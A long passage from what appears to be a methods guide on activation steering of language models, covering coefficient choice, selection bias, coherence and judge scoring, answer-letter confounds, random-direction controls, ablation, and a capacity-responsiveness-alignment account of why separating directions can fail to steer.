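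The range of usable coefficients varies widely between models. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scaled their vectors to make steering comparable across layers, then found the widest range of coefficients that didn't damage the text. The limit was between 0.008 and 0.06 for Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and between 0.3 and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher using traitinterp on a new model should therefore try some much smaller starting coefficients.

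### Keeping the best of many results

By default, traitinterp searches the layers between 30 and 60 per cent of the model's depth. In Llama 3.1 8B that is about ten layers, and testing five coefficients at each gives about 50 results. Picking the best one favours results that scored well by chance, especially with only five questions.

Suppose a direction has no effect, and chance makes each question's score change with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average change over five questions then has a standard deviation of 15/√5, or 6.7 points. The highest of 50 independent averages will typically be about 2.25 standard deviations above zero, so the useless direction appears to raise the trait score by about 15 points. Results from neighbouring layers are similar, so the real bias is smaller, but not zero.

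The remedy is to keep the layer and coefficient that scored best and test them once on fresh questions. With 50 questions, the standard deviation of the average falls to 2.1 points, and a single test leaves no best result to select. Tan and colleagues split each dataset in advance, using 40 per cent for extraction, 10 per cent for choosing the layer and 50 per cent for the final test. Running the whole search on several random directions also shows how large a rise it produces without a trait direction.

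### Where coherence breaks down

Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B along directions for six traits, including sycophancy, malice and humour. Coherence collapsed at smaller coefficients, and more steeply, when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. They suggest that amplification pushes the model towards text unlike anything it normally writes. A coefficient that is safe for suppressing a trait may therefore be too large for amplifying it.

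Much of this damage did not show up on standard benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5 per cent for every trait except hallucination, even at coefficients where the written answers had become incoherent. Presumably a model can still choose the correct option when it can no longer write coherently. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, was also a poor guide to the damage. In Qwen, it worsened about equally when steering in either direction, whereas coherence worsened more in one direction than in the other.

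Ong and colleagues nevertheless used perplexity to limit the coefficients. They accepted a range if perplexity rose by at most 20 per cent and the answers were not too repetitive, so some incoherent answers may have passed.

A coherence score can also be too strict. The score Izawa and colleagues used penalises hallucinations, so in a test of a hallucination direction, a coherence limit may exclude answers because the steering worked. Researchers should compare the coherence and trait rubrics and remove any overlap.

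Comparing two directions at the same coefficient can be unfair, because one may damage the text more. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead compares trait scores at a coherence of 80. It searches for coefficients that give coherence just above and just below 80, then interpolates between their trait scores. If a direction gives a trait score of 50 at a coherence of 84, and 62 at a coherence of 78, its trait score at 80 is 50 + (4/6) × 12 = 58.

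### Judge scores, logits and slopes

For open text, the usual outcome measure is a judge's score. Ong and colleagues had a judge rate each answer on 67 behaviours, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4, and averaged the ratings using the probability the judge gave to each. If the judge gives the four ratings probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the score is

0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.9.

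This picks up small shifts that a whole-number rating would miss, though a reader might not notice them either.

A judge's reliability can vary by trait. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviours met the researchers' standard of 0.70. Answer length can also bias a judge's scores. One of Herbster and colleagues' methods for steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high coefficients. A judge might rate the longer answers as more compassionate simply because they contain more sympathetic sentences.

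For multiple-choice questions, Tan and colleagues used the logit difference,

m = logit(trait answer) − logit(other answer).

If these are the only two answers, the probability of the trait answer is σ(m). Raising m from 0 to 1 lifts that probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 3 to 4 lifts it only from 0.95 to 0.98. Both are the same change in logit difference, so that measure is less sensitive to where the model started. The logit difference can also rise with little change in the model's behaviour. Raising m from −4 to −3 lifts the probability of the trait answer only from 0.02 to 0.05.

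To combine results from several coefficients, Tan and colleagues fitted a straight line to m at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They called its slope steerability:

slope = Σ(c − c̄)(m − m̄) / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ and m̄ are averages. If m is −0.5, 0.2 and 1.1 at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1.6/2 = 0.8. A positive slope means that m tends to rise with the coefficient, and using every coefficient avoids picking the luckiest one. However, a straight line fits badly if the effect levels off or reverses. Ong and colleagues, who also measured slopes, found significant curvature in 12 to 23 per cent of the prompt-level results they tested, compared with the 5 per cent that chance would produce.

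The slope also needs to be calculated separately for each question, because an average can hide questions on which steering had the wrong effect. For example, slopes of 2.0 and −0.4 average 0.8, even though steering had the opposite of the intended effect on the second question. In some of Tan and colleagues' datasets, the questions formed two distinct groups, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on one of them.

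### The answer-encoding audit

A direction can raise a multiple-choice score by favouring an answer's letter rather than its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests for this by keeping the direction fixed and changing what the letters mean. The model has to classify a behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. During extraction, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Suppose the direction should push the model towards "expected", and A now means expected. The direction should favour A if it represents the label, but still favour C if it represents the letter.

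The audit covered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how much steering increased the difference in log-likelihood between the intended answer and its alternative, after subtracting the effect of random directions of equal length. The second column gives this increase for the original letters, and the third gives it for the labels.

| Meaning of A, B and C | Effect on original letters | Effect on labels |
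|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in extraction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Under the five other letterings, steering always favoured the original letters more than the labels, and in two cases it pushed slightly away from the intended label. The effect of 4.63 under the original lettering looks like control over the model's judgement only if these other results are ignored. A part of the direction with 15.4 per cent of its squared length produced 96.3 per cent of the letter effect.

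The result does not hold everywhere. When the researchers also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers, Qwen's answers followed the labels more than the letters. On a different dataset about social norms, steering followed the labels under all five new letterings. Each multiple-choice result therefore needs to be checked separately.

Extracting the direction before the answer options appeared reduced the letter effect by 98 per cent. Swapping the letters during extraction does not fully solve the problem. When Tan and colleagues did this, steering still worked better towards one letter, which was B for corrigibility and A for a dataset on self-awareness.

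Open answers don't use answer letters, and testing on them can lead to a different conclusion. The same audit tested the published Llama 2 directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, using three judge models to score 918 open answers. Hallucination rose in both multiple-choice and open answers, while refusal rose strongly only in multiple choice and did not rise in open answers. Sycophancy rose by 1.11 on the judges' scale but fell by 0.48 on the multiple-choice measure. That fall is consistent with the slight drop in multiple-choice probability that Panickssery and colleagues had reported. Anyone who judged the sycophancy direction by its multiple-choice score would have rejected it, even though it made the models' written answers more sycophantic.

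### Control directions

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can change what a model writes. A model that no longer answers the question may agree with whatever the user said, and a judge may count that as sycophancy. The standard control is to steer with random vectors of the same length.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this control for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. They extracted the direction from 200 questions in TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, and tested it on the other 617. They added it at every token with coefficients from −5 to 5, where each unit was 5 per cent of the average activation length. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 0.56 without steering, 0.61 at −5 and 0.52 at 5. The error rate fell by 9.1 percentage points between −5 and 5, but only by about four between no steering and 5.

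They compared this with a random direction and with one orthogonal (at right angles) to the learned direction. Positive figures below mean that the error rate was lower at 5 than at −5.

| Model | Learned | Random | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | +9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +10.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
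| Gemma 2 2B | +2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The evidence is good for the first three models and weak for the last three. If we treat the answers at −5 and 5 as independent, the difference between two error rates on 617 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so chance could produce a difference of up to about 5.5 points. Comparing the answers question by question might reduce this uncertainty.

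Cho and colleagues subtract the orthogonal direction's effect from the learned direction's effect and report a difference of at least 4 points in every model. For Gemma, the difference is 2.8 − (−4.5) = 7.3. But the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, and reversing it would change −4.5 to +4.5 and the difference to −1.7. Comparing the sizes of the effects is safer, and in Gemma both controls had a larger effect than the learned direction.

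The two controls are also nearly the same vector. Cho and colleagues made the orthogonal direction by taking the random one and removing its component along the learned direction. That component is small, because a random direction is already almost perpendicular to the learned one. Twenty separate random directions would be more informative. If the learned direction were no different from a random one, it would have a larger effect than all twenty only 1 time in 21.

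The scoring was also weak. It counted an answer as correct if the answer shared more words with the reference list of correct answers than with the list of incorrect ones. In a separate check, Cho and colleagues found that this method and a judge model often disagreed about whether the tested model's own answers were correct.

A random direction can also be too weak a control, because it lies mostly in dimensions where activations barely vary, while a mean difference tends to lie where they vary more. The answer-encoding audit therefore also drew random directions with the same pattern of variation as real activations. Shuffling the trait labels and then extracting a mean difference in the usual way gives a similar control.

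### Matching the side effect on neutral text

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. To compare them fairly, a researcher can choose coefficients that change the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the unsteered model's probability for each possible next token and q is the steered model's, then

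KL = Σ p · ln(p/q).

The divergence is zero when steering doesn't change the token probabilities. Suppose the unsteered model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If steering changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. If it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

Sadeghi and Becker averaged this divergence over neutral sentences and compared all their directions at the same small average divergence, which they set separately for each model and concept. For small coefficients, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the coefficient. If a trait direction gives a divergence of 0.02 and a random one gives 0.005 at the same coefficient, doubling the random direction's coefficient makes the two divergences about equal.

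The sentences used for this matching should not appear in the final test. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses separate examples for extraction, calibration and testing. It also tests positive and negative steering on the same prompts with the same random numbers, so that sampling randomness affects both signs alike.

Sadeghi and Becker point out that matching divergence on neutral text does not guarantee equal disruption on the task. For example, a direction could leave sentences about the weather unchanged and still damage answers about the user's business plan. Coherence scores on the test questions help detect such damage.

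### The trait itself and the other traits

Before measuring side effects, Ong and colleagues checked whether each direction changed the behaviour it was meant to change. They extracted mean-difference directions for 67 behaviours, such as concision and empathy, and steered with them on six kinds of prompt. A direction passed this self-effect check if it significantly moved its behaviour's score the right way on at least one kind of prompt and did not significantly move it the wrong way on any.

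| Model | Directions that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52 of 67 | 78% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 of 67 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 of 67 | 70% |

Between 22 and 30 per cent of the directions failed even this fairly lenient standard. Ong and colleagues used one layer per model for all behaviours, so some might have passed with other settings. On Gemma-3-12B, they found no usable range of coefficients for a direction meant to make the model verify its work, but the corresponding directions passed on the other two models.

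A direction that passed usually had significant effects on about 22 to 33 other behaviours as well, typically changing their scores by 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. In a small check, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. One pattern, from terse answers to elaborate ones, explained about 64 per cent of the variation in these effects. If a sycophancy direction also makes answers more elaborate, part of its sycophancy score may therefore come from the elaboration. Steering with a direction for elaboration and scoring the answers for sycophancy would show how much.

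Similar directions do not reliably have similar side effects. No version of cosine similarity explained more than 23 per cent of the variation in these effects. Cosine similarity is also the same whichever direction comes first, so it cannot capture effects that depend on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. To find out whether a sycophancy direction weakens refusals, a researcher has to steer with it and measure refusals.

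### Adding a direction and removing it

Adding a direction moves every activation by the same amount. Removing it, or projecting it out, deletes each activation's component along the direction:

h′ = h − (v·h)v,

where v has length 1. Take the earlier example of h = (2, −1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), with a score of 3.6. Removing v gives (−0.16, −1, 0.12), which has a score of 0. Steering with a negative coefficient does something else. With c = −5, it takes an activation with a score of 3.6 to −1.4, and one with a score of −0.2 to −5.2, whereas removal takes both to 0.

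Adding the direction tests whether more of it is enough to produce the trait, while removing it tests whether the trait depends on the direction. The removal test therefore requires questions on which the unsteered model already shows the trait.

| Adding raises the trait | Removing lowers the trait | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The direction can produce the trait, and the model relies on it in these answers |
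| Yes | No | The direction can produce the trait, but the model can also produce it without the direction |
| No | Yes | The model needs the direction, but more of it is not enough, or removal damaged something else |
| No | No | Neither test found an effect |

A score of zero is not always neutral. If ordinary answers average 12 along v and sycophantic ones average 18, removal puts every activation far outside both groups. Setting the score to 12 instead avoids this:

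h′ = h − (v·h − 12)v.

Removing a random direction is also a weak control for removing v, because it barely changes the activation. If an activation has 4,096 numbers and length 40, its score along a random direction is typically about 40/√4,096, or 0.6, while removing v might take away a component of length 12. A fairer control is to subtract a random vector of length 12.

The outcome measure also matters. When Cho and colleagues removed the information about correctness that a linear probe could use, the AUROC in Qwen2-7B fell from 0.91 to 0.51. They conclude that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness. Their result concerns what can be read from the activations, since they did not measure whether the model then gave more wrong answers. Elazar and colleagues had earlier measured the effect on the model's output, and found that removing readable information sometimes made almost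 no difference.

### Common causes of wrong results

A false positive is a steering effect that does not come from the trait direction, and a false negative is a real effect that the test misses. Many false negatives come from the code. Some software counts the embeddings as layer 0, so "layer 14" can refer to two different places. If steering with a huge coefficient does not change the text at all, the code is probably not adding the direction.

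| Error | Cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The researcher kept the best of many runs | Test the winner once on fresh questions |
| False positive | The judge rewards length or certain words | Compare its scores with human ratings and with answers of similar length |
| False positive | The direction favours an answer letter | Change what the letters mean, and test open answers |
| False positive | Any equally strong disturbance has the same effect | Steer with several random directions at the same KL divergence |
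| False negative | The coefficient is too small, or so large that the text collapses | Try a wide range, measured as a share of the activation's length |
| False negative | The unsteered model already shows the trait | Choose questions with a lower starting score |
| False negative | Opposite effects on different questions cancel out | Calculate a slope for each question |
| False negative | The layer, token position or sign is wrong | Inspect the activations before and after steering |

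A test with few questions can also miss a real effect, so a null result should come with a margin of error. With 50 questions and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 per cent margin is about 4 points either way. If steering raised the average sycophancy score by 1 point, a true effect above about 5 points would be unlikely. That conclusion would apply only to the layer, positions and coefficient the researcher tried.

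## Why a direction that separates can leave the output unchanged

Suppose a candidate direction separates held-out scenarios perfectly, but steering with it has no detectable effect in a careful test with many questions. A model with only two numbers in each activation shows how both results can be true.

### A model with two coordinates

Suppose coordinate 1 of an activation carries the trait and coordinate 2 carries a trace of the prompt's format. In the later layers, only coordinate 1 affects which words the model writes. Trait activations are higher on average by 2 on coordinate 1 and by 1 on coordinate 2, so the mean difference is (2, 1). Within each class, the two coordinates vary independently. Coordinate 1 has a standard deviation of 2 because it varies between scenarios, while coordinate 2 has a standard deviation of only 0.1 because all the prompts in a set share a format.

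The Fisher discriminant then divides each entry of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance:

(2/2², 1/0.1²) = (0.5, 100),

which is about (0.005, 1) when scaled to length 1. Its d-prime is √(2²/2² + 1²/0.1²) = √101, or about 10. Along the mean difference, the class averages are √5 = 2.24 apart and the standard deviation is 1.79, so d-prime is only 1.25.

| | Fisher discriminant | Mean difference |
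|---|---|---|
| Direction, scaled to length 1 | (0.005, 1) | (0.894, 0.447) |
| D-prime | 10 | 1.25 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Change in coordinate 1 from a push of length 4 | 0.02 | 3.58 |

The Fisher discriminant separates better, but a push along it hardly changes coordinate 1, the coordinate that affects the output. Raising coordinate 1 by 2 would take a push of length 400, which would also shift coordinate 2 by 4,000 of its standard deviations. That shift is harmless here because the later layers don't use coordinate 2, but a push of that size in a real model would almost certainly ruin the text.

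Using the mean difference solves the problem in this example, but it doesn't help if the scenarios never brought out the trait. The two sets then differ only in format, and the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant are both (0, 1). This direction separates held-out scenarios perfectly, with a d-prime of 10, but adding it at any coefficient leaves coordinate 1 unchanged. The first principal component of the pair differences would be (1, 0), because coordinate 1 varies most. Adding it would change the trait, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so a researcher who selected candidates by separation would discard it.

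### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and then tried to interpret the weights. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes filters, which are weights that extract a signal from the measurements, from patterns, which describe how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. It warns that a surgeon who relied on large classifier weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

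Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first picks up the signal s plus interference d, such as a heartbeat, and the second picks up only the interference:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers s exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in the first channel. The filter gives the second channel a large weight to cancel the heartbeat.

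If (x₁, x₂) is an activation, steering it by adding the pattern (1, 0) is equivalent to raising s by 1. Adding the filter (1, −1) is equivalent to raising s by 2 and lowering d by 1. Unlike in the two-coordinate model, the filter isn't a weak push here, but it has the side effect of changing d, which is unrelated to the signal.

A filter can give its largest weight to a channel whose average is the same in both classes. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, only the first channel's average differs between the classes, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best filter gives the first channel a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, because the second channel helps cancel noise in the first. Using both channels raises the correlation between the score and the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

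To convert a filter w into its pattern, up to a scale factor, one multiplies it by Σₕ, the covariance matrix of all the activations with both classes pooled. Sadeghi and Becker show that applying this to the Fisher discriminant gives back the mean difference. Write Δ for μ₊ − μ₋ and Σ for the within-class covariance. With classes of equal size, the pooled covariance is Σ plus the spread caused by the gap between the averages, which is ΔΔᵀ/4. Therefore

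ΣₕΣ⁻¹Δ = Δ + Δ(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)/4 = (1 + d′²/4)Δ,

where d′ is the Fisher discriminant's d-prime. In the two-coordinate model, d′² is 101 and the result is 26.25 × (2, 1), which points along the mean difference.

This is a good reason to try steering with the mean difference even when a fitted probe reads the trait better, but it does not guarantee that the steering will work. A pattern includes every difference between the class averages, so (2, 1) still contains format. If a signal consists only of format, its correct pattern is (0, 1). Haufe and colleagues make the related point that a pattern can be correct only if the filter has isolated the right signal.

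The later layers also have their own filter, which the contrasting scenarios do not reveal. In the two-coordinate model, that filter is (1, 0), so the most effective push of a given length is in that direction, which is neither the Fisher discriminant nor the mean difference. Predicting the effect of a push requires measuring how the model's output responds to it.

### Three factors that determine the effect

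In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) start from the output and work backwards. They choose a set of tokens that express a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and measure the concept by the total probability of those tokens. If pᵢ is the probability of token i, and rᵢ is 1 for tokens in the set and 0 for all others, this total is Σ rᵢpᵢ.

Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the logits by approximately u = Jv, where J is the Jacobian from the discussion of whether steering can identify a single direction. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so it changes by approximately

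Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū = Σ pⱼuⱼ.

Here ū is the average logit change, weighted by probability. A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than this average. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

Σ rᵢΔpᵢ ≈ Σ pᵢrᵢ(uᵢ − ū) = Cov(r, u),

the covariance between belonging to the concept and gaining in logit, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

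change in the concept ≈ σ(u) × σ(r) × Corr(r, u).

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how unevenly the push changes the logits. Responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's total probability, so it is highest at P = 0.5 and close to zero when the concept is very unlikely or nearly certain. Alignment measures whether the logits that rise most belong to the concept's tokens.

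The table works through four cases with a vocabulary of three tokens, of which only the first expresses the concept.

| Token probabilities | Logit changes | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.001, 0.666, 0.333 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.30 | undefined | 0 |
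| 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 0, 2, 0 | 0.98 | 0.30 | −0.41 | −0.12 |

In the second row, the push raises the same logit by the same amount as in the first, but the effect is about 90 times smaller. Capacity and responsiveness both fall here. They are not independent, because both weight tokens by probability. In the third row, every logit rises equally, so the probabilities stay the same. In the last row, the push promotes a competing token, and the concept becomes less likely.

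These estimates are accurate only for small changes. In the first row, raising the first logit by 2 increases the token's probability from 0.10 to 0.45, a gain of 0.35 instead of the estimated 0.18. For a logit change of 0.2, the estimate is 0.018 and the true gain is 0.0195.

The formula also explains the two-coordinate model. The later layers don't use coordinate 2, so a push affects the logits only through coordinate 1. At equal length, the Fisher discriminant has about 1/180 the capacity of the mean difference, but the same responsiveness and alignment. Responsiveness doesn't depend on the direction, so it can explain why every direction fails on a particular question but not why one succeeds where another fails.

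### How many directions affect the output

Shafran and Geva measured these factors in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They chose 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, and 304 sentence openings such as "The main takeaway is". GPT-4.1-mini completed each opening once for every concept and once neutrally. They used these texts to compute mean differences and train linear probes at five depths in each model.

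They counted a token as expressing a concept if it appeared in the concept's training texts but never in the neutral ones. There were only 243 neutral training sentences, so many of the counted tokens probably have little to do with the concept. The method also works less well for traits that a model can express in ordinary words. For example, a model can give in to a false objection by saying "yes", which a neutral sentence could easily contain.

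To test capacity, they pushed activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths. For a small steering coefficient c, the theory predicts that the KL divergence between the original and steered token probabilities is

KL ≈ c²σ(Jv)²/2,

and the measured divergences closely followed this prediction. The formula helps to interpret comparisons at equal divergence on neutral text, such as those by Sadeghi and Becker. Matching the divergence approximately matches the coefficient times the capacity on that text. If two directions then have different steering effects, the difference must come from alignment, from capacity that changes between the neutral text and the test questions, or from pushes too large for the approximation.

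They next measured how many dimensions of the activation the output is sensitive to. They applied the participation ratio, used earlier to measure how activations vary, to the output's sensitivity. The median was between 23 and 47 dimensions, depending on the model, or roughly 1 per cent of the total. It was lowest in the early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in the late layers.

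Shafran and Geva used the Jacobian to measure effects on the output directly, which supplies some of the evidence missing from Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that many vectors can steer equally well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output was sensitive to a median of about 47 of 4,096 dimensions. But those dimensions change with the text, so a vector that has no effect in one context may change the output in another.

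Shafran and Geva also conclude that only this small set of directions affects the output. A participation ratio can't establish that, because it stays low even when many other dimensions have small effects. Even random directions had some capacity. Mean differences had 90 per cent more, and probes had 38 per cent more. If 47 of 4,096 dimensions shared all the sensitivity equally, a random direction would have about √(47/4,096), or 11 per cent, of the maximum capacity. A mean difference with 1.9 times as much would reach about 20 per cent, so most of its length would lie in dimensions that have little effect on the output.

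### Likely words and changing contexts

To study responsiveness, Shafran and Geva examined which tokens gained probability under steering. They ranked all tokens by their probability without steering, then increased the steering strength as long as a judge's average fluency rating stayed at or above 0.8 out of 1. Tokens ranked in the top 2.5 per cent received about 94.5 per cent of the probability gains. Random directions gave a similar result, which suggests that which tokens can gain probability depends more on the context than on the direction.

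Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the top 2.5 per cent contains 3,200 of them, including many the model would almost never choose. A token that rose from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.3 would count as already likely if it ranked in the top 3,200 before steering. The result therefore shows that fluent steering rarely promotes words that make no sense in the context, but steering may still make an unlikely word common.

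Shafran and Geva then computed the best-aligned direction for the same concept in different contexts. These directions were nearly perpendicular in the early layers, and in the later layers their cosine similarity was still below 0.2 for most models. When they used a direction from one context in another, it kept less than 10 per cent of the best possible alignment in the early layers and at most 40 per cent in the later ones.

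These figures may overstate how much useful steering directions vary. The calculation maximises alignment, a correlation that ignores the size of the logit changes, so it can select a direction that barely changes the logits. The Fisher discriminant can similarly select a direction along which activations barely vary. A fixed mean difference often steers across many contexts, so some of its effect must carry over from one context to another.

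One example shows why position matters. The model reads "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the researcher adds a direction for green at one of the tokens. The final token has more capacity than the earlier word "green", but its alignment is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 for the earlier word. Adding the direction at the earlier word has an estimated 3.2 times as large an effect on the next-token probability of "green" as adding it at the final token.

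### When one factor is low

Shafran and Geva next measured all three factors together on 16,000 passages of web text. They added each concept's mean difference at one of the last eight tokens and recorded the change in the concept's probability at the final token. For each factor, they compared cases in the top quarter with cases in the bottom quarter.

When capacity was low but responsiveness and alignment were high, the gain in concept probability was 84 per cent smaller than when all three were high. Low responsiveness reduced the gain by 95 per cent, and low alignment could make the concept less likely. When all three were low, the effect was close to zero.

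Part of this result follows from the formula, because a product shrinks when one of its factors does. The experiment also shows that the approximation remains useful for pushes of a realistic size, and that the factors vary enough in ordinary text to make a large difference. The 84 and 95 per cent figures depend on how far apart the top and bottom quarters are, so they don't show that responsiveness is inherently more important than capacity.

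A test on generated text gives stronger practical evidence. At each step of writing, Shafran and Geva estimated the effect of steering at every preceding token, then steered only at the quarter of tokens with the best estimates. A judge scored the text for expression of the concept and for fluency, and they combined the two into one score between 0 and 1. Compared with steering at a random quarter of the tokens, this improved the score in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44 per cent on average. In Mistral, the average score was 0.40 with the best tokens, 0.25 with random ones and 0.22 with the worst.

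All these measurements cover only a few tokens at a time. The formula can include later tokens by adding up the effects at each position, but it keeps those tokens fixed. In a real answer, steering might change "No" to "Yes", and every later sentence would then build on the new word. The formula can therefore underestimate a direction's effect on a whole answer.

### Restricting a probe to effective directions

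If a probe reads the concept partly from dimensions that have little effect on the output, removing those dimensions should make it steer better. Shafran and Geva selected the 128 directions with the greatest average capacity for each concept and layer, then trained a linear probe that could use only those directions. They steered the model with this constrained probe and with an ordinary one on 16 neutral sentence openings, choosing the coefficient on some openings and scoring the results on others.

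| Model | Median number of sensitive dimensions | Median improvement in steering score over ordinary probes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.8 | 118% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.3 | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.1 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 17% |

The median accuracy of the probes fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. In the two-coordinate model, restricting a probe to coordinate 1 would cause a much larger drop, from an AUROC of 1.00 to 0.76. The more effective dimensions must therefore also have contained most of the information that the ordinary probes used.

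The two models with the fewest sensitive dimensions improved most, as expected if more of their ordinary probes' length lay outside those dimensions, but four models are too few to establish the pattern. The constrained probes also often did only about as well as the mean difference, which takes much less computation. The experiment is therefore more useful for explaining why probes steer poorly than for justifying a replacement for the mean difference.

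### Perfect separation with a reversed effect

A mean difference can also fail to steer the model, or even have the opposite of the intended effect. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two sets with a cross-validated AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward, and the mean difference also separated them perfectly. They hoped that pushing towards "invented" would make the model decline to answer, but it declined less often and made up more answers.

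Galeone and colleagues suggest that the mean difference captured the structure of the prompts. They also attribute the reversed effect to a mechanism that copies the name from the question into the answer. The activations probably contained information about name familiarity, since one attention head separated obscure real names from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993. The mean difference could include both familiarity and prompt structure, and we can't tell from the steering result how much of each it contained.

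A direction taken from the output vocabulary worked better. The model's last step multiplies the activation by a matrix with one row per token, and adding a token's row to the activation tends to raise that token's logit. Galeone and colleagues averaged the rows for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The". Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 per cent on 100 questions about invented things and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real things.

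Responsiveness would explain that selectivity. If "Unfortunately" is already a plausible first word when a prompt contains an unfamiliar name, a modest rise in its logit can make it the most likely one. After a question about France, the word's probability may be so low that the same rise leaves the output unchanged. This is a hypothesis, because Galeone and colleagues did not measure responsiveness.

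The same group found a case in which a tiny push changed the output. Gemma normally put code-block markers around its output in JSON, a structured data format. The group subtracted the vocabulary row for the marker from the row for an opening brace and added the result in layers 20 to 25. A push only 0.6 per cent as long as the activation removed the markers on all 32 arithmetic questions, while none of 100 random directions did. The mean difference between activations with and without the markers was nearly perpendicular to this direction. A direction that passes a test only when the push is half as long as the activation may therefore have very little of its length in the dimensions that affect the output.

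### Recording a decision already made

The failures described so far occur when later layers ignore the direction or use it for something else. This can happen when the direction records the result of an earlier computation. For example, a direction extracted from whole answers might record only that an answer contains compliments. It would separate flattering answers from accurate ones, but adding it might not make the model write more compliments.

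The order of the layers limits what steering can change. A vector added at layer 20 cannot affect layer 12, except through the words the model then writes. Suppose layer 12 determines whether the model will praise or criticize, and the activation at layer 20 contains both that decision and a separate record of it. Adding more of the record leaves the decision unchanged. It could still affect the answer if a layer after 20 uses the record, so a direction that results from a decision is not necessarily ineffective.

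In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) provide suggestive evidence from an arithmetic puzzle. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters to combine up to six numbers to reach a target. The model wrote out each step and could return to an earlier state when an attempt failed. Linear probes predicted whether its final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that was above chance early in the solution and rose to about 0.94 by the end.

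One would expect that rise if the activations increasingly record how the attempt has gone. Nwadike and colleagues steered with the probes, with mean differences and with vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely, and found no consistent improvement. In their tests of attention heads on 256 problems, the best mean difference corrected five answers and spoiled four, and the best optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three. Steering all 22 heads with probe directions corrected three and spoiled seven. For the best mean difference, the 95 per cent margin on the change in accuracy is about 2.3 percentage points either way, so an improvement of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

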